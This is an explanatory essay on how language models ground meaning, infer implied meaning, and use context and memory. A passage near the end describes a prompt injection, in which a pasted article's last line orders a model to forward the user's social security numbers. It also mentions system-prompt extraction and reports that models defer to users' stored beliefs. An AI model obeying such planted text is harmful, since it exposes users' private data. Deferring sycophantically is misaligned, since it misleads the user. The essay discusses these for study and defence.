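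Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus would eventually give itself away. People keep forming new intentions, they argue, so it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, points out that Bender and Koller illustrated their claim with output from GPT-2, an early model, and that the conclusion applies less to current ones. Plausible answers count against the prediction, but they don't refute the third premise, which is about what a learner could know, not how well it could imitate.

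*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that it is a mistake to treat "understanding" as a single thing. It concedes that no language model can carry out instructions in the world by itself, but maintains that one could in principle master language much as a person does. An assistant with access to a calendar can also carry out some instructions.

### What mutual belief adds

On Bender and Koller's account, joint attention matters for learning language: child and adult attend to the same thing, and each is aware that the other does. They cite evidence that Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and that toddlers of 18 to 20 months pick up a new word from someone attending to the same object as they are, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Joint attention is also one of the ordinary ways two people acquire common ground.

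A model could know the meaning of every word in a request and still lack common ground with the user, because Clark's definition also requires each party to believe that the other has the knowledge. *AI and World Models* (2026) explains that each person has a separate mental representation of the common ground and uses it to decide, for example, whether "we" means the two people talking or includes their friend Fred. A model would need some internal state that serves the same purpose and roughly matches the user's.

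Experimenters can separate having information from knowing that someone else has it. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) used a storytelling game in which two models received the same stories, and varied whether each was told that the other had them too. The models scored well when they had both the stories and this information. The result shows that a model can use a statement about who knows what, but it doesn't settle whether the model believes the statement.

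In Stalnaker's account of common ground, the parties need only accept a fact, not believe it. If a user mentions a Friday meeting and the system consistently plans around it, the system at least behaves as if it accepts that the meeting is on Friday. Someone who thinks acceptance requires a conscious mind will say the system only usefully imitates common ground, but the designer's work is much the same either way.

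Common ground also requires the user to believe that she and the system share the information. Her earlier messages are the best candidates, since she typed them and can expect the system to have them. The system may receive her phone's region setting without her realising, in which case the setting is evidence about her but not yet common ground.

### Meaning without coconuts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject what they see as the octopus argument's starting assumption, that a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. They think this is wrong even for people. Anyone can understand "aphid-sized accordion", though no such thing exists. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, because what makes it a stamp is that somebody pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On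 this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to "letter", "payment" and "delivery".

A text-only model can learn many of those relations. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out gravity from the Moon's movements. They argue that human concepts produced the text, just as gravity produced the movements, so a learner can work back to some of the cause. They grant that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut and lacks part of the concept, such as what a coconut looks like, but it would have other parts.

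Piantadosi and Hill's theory works well for words such as "refund" or "deadline", which get most of their sense from other words and from social practices. It is less convincing as an answer to Bender and Koller's first premise, which concerns what speakers intend to convey as well as the objects they talk about. Piantadosi and Hill discuss intention separately. They think large models probably plan in some implicit way and represent the situation under discussion, but they present this as an interpretation, not a finding.

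Later evidence weakens the third premise. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers can map word representations from language models onto representations from vision models accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text alone. Text must therefore carry some information about how the visible world is organised. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn against concluding that the words refer to anything, because mappings between two sets of items are easy to find. Many networks of words could also be coherent without describing our world, so something has to connect a network to our world.

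### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look to a word's history for what ties it to the thing it refers to. They describe Luke, a logic student whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel did. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief fits Gödel better, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be referring to anyone.

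A model's training text comes from the same community as Luke's sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that a model receives words with a history of referring, rather than bare form, whether or not it has access to that history. They also point out that Bender and Koller ask a different question, about what a system can learn. The two conclusions are compatible. A model's word "Peano" could refer to Peano even if the model had no idea how he differed from Gödel, which is roughly Luke's position.

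Luke can refer to Peano because he belongs to the linguistic community, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to it too. A model's ordinary use of language suggests that it does, but membership might require an intention to use words as others do, and perhaps consciousness or goals of one's own. They ask sceptics not to demand more of a model than of a child, and they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. Most people would presumably say that Izzy refers to Peano when he types the name. A sceptic can reply that Izzy also types "Get me out of here!" and, unlike a model, certainly wants something.

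Belonging to language communities could even make a designer's job harder, because a model trained on British and American text inherits two histories for "biscuit". Mandelkern and Linzen agree that membership of many communities may leave a model's reference indeterminate, and say that people have the same problem on a smaller scale. When a Londoner asks the assistant for a biscuit recipe, it has to settle on one of those histories, and its membership of both communities doesn't determine which.

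### How an internal state could be about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would connect a model's internal states, and not just its words, to the world, a connection they call referential grounding. They draw on philosophical theories of mental representation to set two conditions. First, the state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. Second, the system's history of learning or selection must have given the state a function, so that the state, unlike smoke, can be wrong.

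They argue that models get the information through people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, and training text extends this chain to models. A model's function can come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rank a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. If the raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the function of producing truths, and a false answer is a failure of that function.

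The argument is weakest where it relies on raters, who can reward only what they believe to be true or what they happen to like. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything, and they deny that images would solve the grounding problem. Even a model that learned from complete recordings of everything that millions of people had seen, heard and done would have no direct contact with what was recorded.

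They set aside conversational grounding, which they call communicative grounding, because two parties can agree on a meaning only if their own representations already have meaning. But they also say that speakers need it, because two people may connect the same word to the world in different ways and have to work together to be sure they mean the same thing. Even if a model's words "March" and "April" refer to the right months, it still has to find out which month a user meant by "03/04".

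### Theories written for two people

Everyone in this dispute borrows from theories about human speakers, which Gvoždiak thinks fit language models badly. Grice's listener reasons about a cooperative speaker, while a language model estimates which words are likely, so scoring it on Grice's maxims may measure the wrong thing. Gvoždiak cites evidence that models do better on tasks that are common in their training data than on equally difficult rare ones, a pattern that a theory of rational conversation does not predict.

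He prefers probabilistic pragmatics, which treats interpretation as weighing uncertain readings, and considers it closer to how models work. But the two are less similar than he suggests, because these theories assign probabilities to what a speaker might mean, while a model assigns them to the next piece of text. The best-known version also keeps Grice's assumption that speakers try to communicate efficiently.

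When AI engineers talk about a model's context, they usually mean its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, or sometimes its training data. In linguistics, the word can mean the time, place and possible world in which someone speaks, as David Lewis uses it, or the assumptions that the speakers share, as Stalnaker uses it. A context window could hold every email a user has ever sent without establishing which of them she has in mind when she writes "as we agreed".

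Gvoždiak uses the term "context frustration" for what happens when users supply more and more context and the system still misses what they take for granted. Guides to writing prompts advise users to give the model a role, such as teacher. But this also gives the user a role, probably that of a student, even if she is a fellow teacher who wants a colleague's opinion.

He goes further and claims that a shared context between a person and a model is "in principle unattainable". He says that two people whose assumptions differ tend to move towards agreement, but that the assumptions available to a model can't be compared with a person's. He also relies on the philosopher John Searle's view that no finite list of statements can capture the background to an utterance. If Searle is right, though, two people can't list their background either, and they still understand each other well enough to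 make plans. This point counts against ever writing down the whole context, but it doesn't rule out a user and a model sharing enough of it to agree on a date.

### What "precondition" can mean

A system can interpret a user's request correctly without sharing common ground with her. For example, an assistant that always reads the first number in a date as the month will read every ordinary Chicago date correctly, even with no information about the user. But the same assistant will send a Delhi user's reminder on the wrong day, with no sign that anything has changed.

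Common ground can also form during a conversation. In *References in Conversation Between Experts and Novices*, newcomers to New York learned the names of landmarks as they talked. If an assistant asks "Do you mean 4 March?" and the user says yes, the date becomes common ground, at least in the sense that both can rely on it from then on. They still need some shared starting point. In an example from *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026), Alice and Bob first establish which wall near the train station they are talking about, then add that it has a piece of street art on it. The assistant's question likewise works only if the user can read English and recognises it as a question about her reminder.

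The claim is more plausible when it concerns justified confidence. Suppose that 90 per cent of an assistant's users put the month first. Knowing only this, the assistant can be 90 per cent confident that a randomly chosen user means "4 March". That may be enough for scheduling when to water the plants, but not for a visa appointment. To be more confident, the assistant needs evidence about this user or this message. That evidence needn't be common ground, since a region setting can support the right reading even if the user has forgotten about it.

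Common ground matters most for the user's confidence, because she can't see which interpretation the system chose or what evidence it used. If she asks for a reminder on "03/04" and the system replies "Done", it may have chosen the right date, and on good evidence, but she can't tell. If it replies "Reminder set for Wednesday 4 March", she can correct the date or accept it, and either way she and the system will then be using the same date.

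## Choosing between possible readings of a request

A system that replies "Reminder set for Wednesday 4 March" has already chosen one reading of "03/04" over another. It can treat that choice as inference from evidence. First it lists the meanings the user might have in mind. For each one, it asks how likely a person with that meaning would be to write these words. Then it gives more weight to meanings that the context already makes likely. As a formula:

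P(meaning | words, context) ∝ P(words | meaning, context) × P(meaning | context)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, which is how likely the meaning was before the listener heard the words. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how well the meaning explains the choice of words. The listener calculates the right-hand side for every meaning on the list, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

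A dinner guest who says "It's cold in here" may want the host to close the window or may only be making conversation. A guest could say this for either reason, but the open window and the guest's short sleeves already make the first more likely, so the host closes the window.

### A listener who imagines a speaker

The formula needs an account of how speakers choose their words. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman supplied one in 2012, now known as the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) builds the model in three layers.

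The literal listener, L₀, knows only which utterances are true in which situations:

L₀(m | u) ∝ P₀(m) × T(u, m)

Here m is a meaning and u is an utterance. T(u, m) is 1 if u is true when m is the case, and 0 otherwise. P₀ is the literal listener's prior, which modellers usually set equal for all meanings.

The speaker, S₁, prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning without much effort:

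S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length, and α is how consistently the speaker picks the best utterance. If α is 1 and all utterances have the same cost, then S₁(u | m) ∝ L₀(m | u).

The pragmatic listener, L₁, then works backwards from the utterance to the meaning that probably led the speaker to choose it:

L₁(m | u) ∝ P(m) × S₁(u | m)

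This applies the opening formula again, with the imagined speaker providing the likelihood. As Scontras and colleagues show, that speaker favours utterances that are true, informative and easy to say, which roughly matches Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. The basic model has no counterpart to Relation, the maxim that lets a stranded driver infer that the garage round the corner is open. Later versions partly fill this gap by adding the question that the conversation is meant to answer.

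### Why "some" suggests "not all"

Suppose a host says "Some of the guests have left." Either some guests have left and others remain, or all of them have left, and these two possibilities are equally likely. "Some" is literally true in both cases, since if all the guests have left then some of them have, but "all" is true only in the second. Assume that the host knows which is the case, that she can say only "some" or "all", that both take the same effort to say, and that α is 1.

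1. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. One who hears "all" is certain that everyone has left.
2. If some guests remain, the host can truthfully say only "some", so she says it with probability 1.
3. If everyone has left, she can say either word. "All" would give the literal listener a probability of 1 for the truth and "some" would give 0.5, so she says "all" with probability 1 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3, and "some" with probability 1/3.
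4. The pragmatic listener hears "some" and compares 1 with 1/3. The probability that some guests remain is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

The literal meaning of "some" allows both "all" and "not all". The listener gives "not all" a probability of 0.75 because a host who had seen everyone leave would probably have said so.

The answer changes with the assumptions. If α is 4, the probability rises to 0.94, because the host then hardly ever says "some" when "all" would be true. According to Scontras and colleagues, there is no independent way to set α, so researchers normally choose the value that best fits people's answers.

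The result also depends on the listener's prior belief. Suppose it is three in the morning and the listener is already 90 per cent sure that everyone has gone. The comparison is now 0.1 × 1 against 0.9 × 1/3, so hearing "some" raises the probability of "not all" from 0.10 to 0.25, but "all" is still more likely. A listener can therefore recognise an implicature and still think that it is probably false. Experimenters can measure priors instead of guessing them. In one of Frank and Goodman's tests, people were told that a speaker had used an unknown word to pick out one of three coloured shapes, and they guessed which shape it was.

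The choice of alternatives is a bigger problem. Suppose the host can also say "some but not all" with no penalty for the extra length. She then has a phrase that exactly describes the case where guests remain, and she uses plain "some" only a third of the time, whether or not any guests remain. The probability of "not all" falls back to 0.5 and the implicature disappears. Giving the longer phrase a penalty of one unit raises the probability to 0.63. Linguists have no agreed method for deciding which alternatives belong in the model, and a real user has thousands of ways to phrase a request.

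*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that Grice's account has no useful place for a literal listener. Grice's hearer expects, for instance, a yes or no to an invitation to coffee, and looks for a further meaning when the reply is neither. On this view, a speaker who plans for a listener who understands only the literal meaning is naive rather than pragmatic. This is a good objection to treating the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model as a description of Grice's reasoning, but it matters less if the model is only used to predict which reading people will choose.

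### 3 April or 4 March

Comparing alternatives explains "some", but it doesn't help with "03/04". A writer who meant 3 April could have typed "3 April", and one who meant 4 March could have typed "March 4". Since these alternatives are equally clear, comparing them favors neither reading, and an AI system has to use context to choose.

The calculation is easiest with odds. In this illustration, the odds between 3 April and 4 March start at 1 to 1. Earlier in the chat, the user wrote "fortnight" and "postcode". If someone who puts the day first is 12 times as likely to use such British wording as someone who puts the month first, the odds become 12 to 1 in favour of 3 April, a probability of 12/13, or about 0.92.

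If today is 10 March, someone who meant 4 March would have to be asking almost a year ahead or have lost track of the date. If someone who means 3 April is 20 times more likely to make the request on this day than someone who means 4 March, the odds in favour of 3 April become 240 to 1, a probability of 0.996. The factor is finite because people sometimes lose track of the date.

| What the system knows | Factor favouring 3 April | Probability of 3 April from even odds | Probability of 3 April from odds of 1 to 99 |
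|---|---|---|---|
| Only "03/04" | none | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| British wording as well | 12 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Today's date as well | 20 | 0.996 | 0.71 |

Multiplying the factors assumes that the two clues are independent once the intended date is fixed. That seems reasonable here, since a person's vocabulary has little to do with the day she needs a reminder. It would be a mistake to assume the same of British spelling and a British region setting, because a phone set to the United Kingdom may change "color" to "colour" automatically, so the spelling may add almost no evidence. A system that counted each clue as a factor of 12 would reach odds of 144 to 1 when the evidence might support little more than 12 to 1.

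The last column of the table shows the effect of a bad prior. Suppose a company sets its prior from American customers, 99 per cent of whom put the month first, and then sells the assistant to an office in Manchester. After the British wording, the system still gives 3 April a probability of only 0.11. On 10 March the current date corrects this, but on 1 March both dates lie ahead and the system would probably choose the wrong one. A fixed rule that the month comes first is even worse, because it amounts to a prior of zero for 3 April, which no amount of evidence can raise.

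These sums tell the system which reading is likelier. Whether 0.92 is enough to act on depends on what a wrong reading would cost.

### What a language model does instead

Developers don't program these equations into a language model. The model has no list of candidate meanings and no separate estimate of what a speaker would say. Its interpretation of "03/04" shows only in the text it writes.

Training may still produce similar behaviour, because text is full of people interpreting one another. In a story, when someone asks "Could you close the door?", the other person usually closes it. A report that some of the guests had left often goes on to mention the ones who stayed. Learning such patterns helps a model predict the next words, which training rewards. Human ratings also encourage this behaviour, since people presumably prefer an answer to what they meant over an answer to what they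 literally typed.

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) favours the view that a model learns much of pragmatics in training, but that explicit reasoning still helps with some tasks. This view falls between two extremes. One is that a model can learn all of pragmatics from text, as it learns everything else about a language. The other is that a listener works out each implied meaning on the spot from the literal one.

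Sometimes that reasoning looks a lot like RSA. The study asked Qwen3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for a clue to convey 70 on a scale from colourless (0) to colourful (100). Before answering, the model wrote that "concrete" would be too low and "neon" too high, then chose "sunrise". The resemblance is suggestive, but the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer.

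### How well models recover implied meaning

The first tests of chat-style models used short written scenes. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis et al., 2023) found that models trained to follow instructions were better at inferring implied meanings than models that had only learned to predict text. Hu and colleagues (2023) gave models and people the same multiple-choice questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests and other indirect uses of language. *On the Same Wavelength?* reports that large models generally scored well on such benchmarks and made some of the same mistakes as people.

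Later models did better still. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), GPT-3.5 agreed with the most common human reading 33 per cent of the time, GPT-4 73 per cent and GPT-4o 87 per cent. All three are OpenAI models, and the newest dates from 2024.

Prompts also make a difference. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) reused 520 questions from Hu's test. In one, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of rubbish and asks "Are you going out?" The right answer is that she wants him to take the rubbish with him. GPT-4o got 84.2 per cent right when it gave only its choice, 87.7 per cent when it first reasoned step by step, and 94.0 per cent when the prompt included a short summary of Grice's theory. The last score was above the human score from 2023. GPT-4o improved most on irony, from 69 per cent with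 no reasoning to 92 per cent with the summary. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, improved only from 62.1 to 65.6 per cent overall.

To check that the theory itself was helping, Sato and colleagues also tried irrelevant and invented theories. GPT-4o scored 84.0 per cent when told to think in line with graph theory. The invented "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory" held that anything said within 50 centimetres of the listener is a command. GPT-4o scored 90.0 per cent when the prompt named this theory without explaining it, and 90.2 per cent, a difference of one question, when the prompt named Grice's theory without explaining it. Full summaries of real theories still did clearly better. With a summary of relevance theory, a later refinement of Grice's account, GPT-4o scored 93.5 per cent, almost as much as with the summary of Grice. So part of the gain seems to come from any hint that the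 question is about pragmatics, and the rest from having a real theory explained. Such hints are also safer in this test than in daily use, because nearly every test question depends on something unsaid, while users often mean their requests to an assistant literally.

Multiple-choice questions don't show how uncertain a listener is. *On the Same Wavelength?* used a party game in which one player gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 and another guesses it. In one problem, a player had to convey 70 on a scale from hot to cold and wrote "early winter". People's guesses averaged 76.3. The test had 100 problems, with 40 human guesses for each. On average, people's combined guess missed the target by 9.0 points, compared with 8.5 for Llama 3 70B and 9.9 for Qwen3 32B. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also came close to human accuracy.

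The models' guesses varied much less than people's, though. Human listeners disagreed about how cold early winter is, while a model tended to put nearly all its probability on one or two numbers. An assistant this confident in its reading has little reason to check it with the user.

The researchers also tried combining the RSA equations with the models, using a language model's own guesses as the literal listener and having it generate the alternative clues. This didn't make the models more accurate at understanding clues, perhaps because their guesses were too concentrated for reweighting to change much, or because they were already making similar inferences. It did make them better at giving clues. When Qwen3 32B wrote clues directly, human guesses missed by 15.5 points. With RSA they missed by 11.9, and adding step-by-step reasoning reduced that to 11.6. Clues written by people did best,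 at 9.0, but they had an advantage because the researchers kept only the best of about six human clues for each problem.

### Real conversation is harder

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models in these studies. It tested open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on 271 implicatures. Each model judged whether an implied belief was true or false, and five people rated how likely the belief was. The items came from recorded telephone calls, newspaper articles and dialogues written by researchers.

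| What the item contains | Items | People | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some", implying "not all" | 46 | 1.00 | 1.00 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| An implied cause in a newspaper article | 31 | 0.90 | 0.94 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| A two-line written dialogue | 144 | 0.91 | 0.81 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| A real telephone conversation | 50 | 0.78 | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

Models matched people on the first two kinds but did worse than people on dialogue. On the telephone conversations, every leading model except Llama 3.3 70B scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Both people and models were overhearing these calls, and even the people missed more than a fifth of the implicatures.

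The human and model scores measure slightly different things. A model passed an item if it gave the implied belief a higher probability than its opposite. People passed if their ratings were above their own average across all the items they saw, half of which included a sentence that cancelled the implicature. The human standard is probably easier, so the true gap may be smaller than the table suggests. Models released since then may also do better.

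### Reading too literally and reading in too much

The low scores on telephone calls suggest that the models read too literally. The implied belief was always the right answer, so a model that scored below 0.5 rejected the inference more often than it accepted it. In one call a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays golf near home. Someone who mentions this while chatting about leisure usually has a reason, even though plenty of people live near a golf course and never play. An assistant that read requests this literally would answer "Is there a way to make this paragraph shorter?" with "Yes, there are several", without shortening it.

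Irony can produce the same mistake. In one of Sato and colleagues' questions, a teacher says of a new pupil who did badly in her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The right answer is that he thinks she isn't very clever. GPT-4o got this wrong with every prompt they tried, including the one that explained Grice. They suspect that people would find it hard too, since the teacher could have seen promise in her despite her result.

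The perfect scores on "some" hide the opposite failure. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversation and asked the models only about the belief, such as whether not all places tax a certain thing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still chose "not all" every time. In terms of the formula, the prior was enough to produce this answer without anything from the speaker. The answer is often a sensible guess, since few things are true of all places, but a model that guesses this way can get a perfect score regardless of how it interprets "some", so the score is little evidence of that interpretation.

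A bookkeeper who is halfway through a list tells her assistant, "Some of these customers have paid." She doesn't yet know about the others. If the assistant takes her to mean that the others haven't paid, it may send reminders to people who owe nothing. The RSA calculation gave 0.75 for "not all" only because it assumed that the speaker knew the whole truth. Some versions of the model drop this assumption.

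People also draw this kind of inference more readily from some words than from others. They usually take "some" to mean "not all", but they are much less likely to take "The soup is warm" to mean that it isn't hot. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested small models on 60 word pairs like "warm" and "hot", with 100 sentences for each pair. When Qwen2 models had to choose between sentences such as "The soup is not hot" and "The soup is hot", they drew the inference equally often for every pair under several versions of the question. This is weak evidence that the models read too much into sentences, because they couldn't answer that the sentence left the matter open, and the largest had only 7 billion parameters. Scores based on the probability a model gave to each sentence also agreed poorly with scores based on asking it directly.

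Listeners must also be ready to drop an inference they have drawn. In another item from Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, Bo offers to help and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This suggests that Bo could buy them, but Aya then adds that Cai must have got round to it by now. On the telephone conversations, people drew the inference and then weakened it after the later remark in 72 per cent of cases, while the best model, Qwen 3 32B Thinking, did so in 40 per cent. Much of that gap comes from failing to draw the inference in the first place, since a model gets no credit for dropping an inference it never drew. When the researchers scored only the second step, the same model reached 84 per cent and people reached 92.

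GPT-5.4 kept its original view in 96 per cent of the telephone items when the follow-up was irrelevant, but updated correctly in only 32 per cent when the follow-up weakened the inference. The researchers conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. However, the two figures are hard to compare because a model counted as keeping its view if its probability stayed on the same side of 50 per cent, but counted as updating only if the probability shifted measurably. The researchers also estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from only ten answers per question. If the weakness is real, a user might say that the Friday flight looks good, add that she may have to be in Leeds that day, and find that the assistant has booked it anyway.

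## Supplying the time, place, history and purpose of a request

The current date, 10 March, made it almost certain which date a British user meant by "03/04". A language model has no clock, so other software has to put the date into its input, along with the user's city, open document and requests from last week.

Engineers call this surrounding software the harness. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the harness builds the prompt, calls outside tools, processes the model's answers and tracks the state of a task. The user deals with the model and the harness together, so either can cause a misreading. If an assistant gets "tomorrow" wrong, the model may have reasoned badly, or the harness may have given it the wrong date.

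The harness passes context to the model as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, lists five sources: OpenAI itself (the "system"), the developer of the application, the user, the assistant's own earlier replies, and tools. The user label is also a catch-all for other data, so a "user" message isn't always something a person typed. Engineers usually call the instructions at the start of a conversation the "system prompt", and users often can't see them.

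### What a human helper would already know

The system prompt often includes the date and time, which let the model work out which day "tomorrow" is. But if a server in California supplies its own local time, a user in Sydney who writes "remind me tomorrow" at eight on Tuesday morning will get her reminder on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, because it is still Monday afternoon in California. The date can also be out of date if the harness writes it only when the chat begins and she returns two days later. To prevent these errors, a designer can attach the user's local time to every message, or give the model a clock to consult before it schedules anything. Message times can also help when it is unclear whether a user is following up or changing the subject. In such cases, OpenAI wants the model to consider how long she has been away, and to lean towards treating the earlier context as still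 relevant.

An AI system can get a user's location from her phone's location service, an address in her account or a guess based on her internet connection. The system can then work out where "here" is in "Is there a pharmacy open near here?", but a guess based on the connection will be wrong if it runs through her employer's network in another city. Even a correct location can be irrelevant. A user in Madrid who asks "Will I need a coat?" while packing for Oslo wants the weather in Oslo. The designer has to choose how precise the location should be, since a forecast needs only a city and a pharmacy search needs a street. The user can catch a mistake if the answer names the place.

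The message labels show a person's role in the conversation, but not who the person is. When a developer builds on OpenAI's models, the model can't even tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. An account profile can supply a name and an age, which is enough for "Book my check-up" until a family shares one tablet. Separate profiles help if people remember to switch. Otherwise the designer can aim for answers that suit everyone who might be asking. OpenAI's example is "Is the tooth fairy real?", which may come from a parent with a child listening. The reply it recommends is that some people believe in her, and that what matters is the feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. (Guessing a user's nationality or culture from her wording is a separate problem, with risks of its own.)

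Someone looking over the user's shoulder would understand "Why is this red?", but a model needs a screenshot or a tool that reads the open spreadsheet. A screenshot goes out of date as soon as the user clicks on another cell, and it may include a private message. Text from elsewhere may also contain instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email that summarises it. The article's last line says to search her email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary, point out the line and ask whether she meant it. A designer can reduce these problems by sending only what the user selects, taking a new screenshot before the model acts, and labelling the contents as material to read, not instructions to follow.

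Within a conversation, the harness normally resends the earlier messages with each new one, so the model can interpret a phrase like "the second one". A long conversation may exceed what the model can process. ChatGPT then drops part of it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant messages, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model still receives. She may still be relying on a budget she gave two hours ago that is no longer in the input. The harness could show her which messages were dropped. It could also replace old messages with a summary, which saves space but may omit the detail she refers to next.

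The product someone is using also helps to show what they mean. "How do I return this?" is about shoes in a shop's app and about code in a programming tool. The developer's message usually tells the model which product it is running in and what the product is for. This message fails when a user asks for something the developer didn't foresee. The developer then has to choose between listing more cases and explaining the purpose well enough for the model to work out the rest.

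### How a memory feature works

A new chat normally starts without the old ones. If a user mentions that she is vegetarian while asking about protein, the assistant needs a separate way to bring that fact into later chats. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple design for this that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appear to share. Part of the evidence comes from people who extracted the assistants' system prompts, so the details may vary between products.

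1. The system picks out facts worth keeping. ChatGPT may do this after each turn, and Claude at the end of a session.
2. It saves each fact as a short piece of text, such as "User is vegetarian", in a list with others about her job and family.
3. When she opens a new chat, the system retrieves facts from the list. The simplest systems take all of them, and others take only those that seem related to the new request.
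4. The harness writes these facts into the system prompt, for example as bullet points, and places her new request after them.
5. The model answers the combined text. If she asks what to cook on Sunday, it can suggest a vegetarian dish without her having to repeat herself.

Pulipaka and colleagues write the resulting prompt as p = [M ‖ q], where M is the list of memories, q is the request and the double bar means that q follows M. Adding memories doesn't change the model, which processes "User is vegetarian" like any other text in the prompt. The sentence doesn't show which requests it applies to.

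Systems that select memories in step 3 often compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. If **a** is the embedding of the request and **b** the embedding of a memory, their cosine similarity is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system keeps every memory that scores above a threshold.

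### Using a fact when it matters

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models act on a preference that a user mentioned earlier. Their benchmark, PrefEval, has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request. Each preference comes in three forms, from a direct statement to a passing remark in a longer chat, which makes 3,000 items. For example, a user says that she doesn't like jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. A standard answer would recommend jazz, so the model passes only if it connects the request to her preference. Between the preference and the request, the researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversations between real users and chatbots.

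When ten turns (about 3,000 tokens) separated the request from the preference, most models followed the preference less than 10 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a sentence reminding the model to consider what the user had said she liked. These are the results for one topic, restaurants for travellers:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
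|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Gemini's rise from 7 to 91 per cent shows that at ten turns it could find the preference but seldom used it unless told to. At 300 turns the reminder didn't help Gemini or Claude, so they could probably no longer find the preference. A designer would fix the first problem with an instruction and the second with retrieval, which means searching the conversation for the exchanges most similar to the request and adding them to the prompt. In the study, retrieval worked best for most models.

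All these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. Testing better models also wouldn't show whether they bring up preferences needlessly, because the preference mattered in every request. A model that mentioned the user's tastes in every answer would have done well.

### Ignoring a fact when it doesn't

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether models use stored memories when they are relevant and keep them from affecting the answer when they should not. Each of the 500 samples gives a model between 4 and 16 memories and one request. In 100 samples, a good answer depends on at least one of the memories. In 200, the memories come from another part of the user's life and should have no effect on the answer. In the other 200, the memories record the user's beliefs or self-image, and the question needs an objective answer. Another model graded the replies,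 and its ranking of eight of the models agreed closely with a ranking by six people. The table gives failure rates for four of the 18 models.

| Model | Missed or only partly used a helpful memory | Let an unrelated memory shape the answer | Deferred to a stored belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 4% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 18% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4% | 59.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 13% | 88% |
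| Median of all 18 | 16.5% | 53% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o let few unrelated memories into its answers, but it failed to make full use of more than half of the helpful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, so a model can keep out unrelated memories and still use the helpful ones. The last column covers cases where the model treats a neutral question as a request for agreement because the prompt records what the user already thinks. Every model in the table did worst on these cases.

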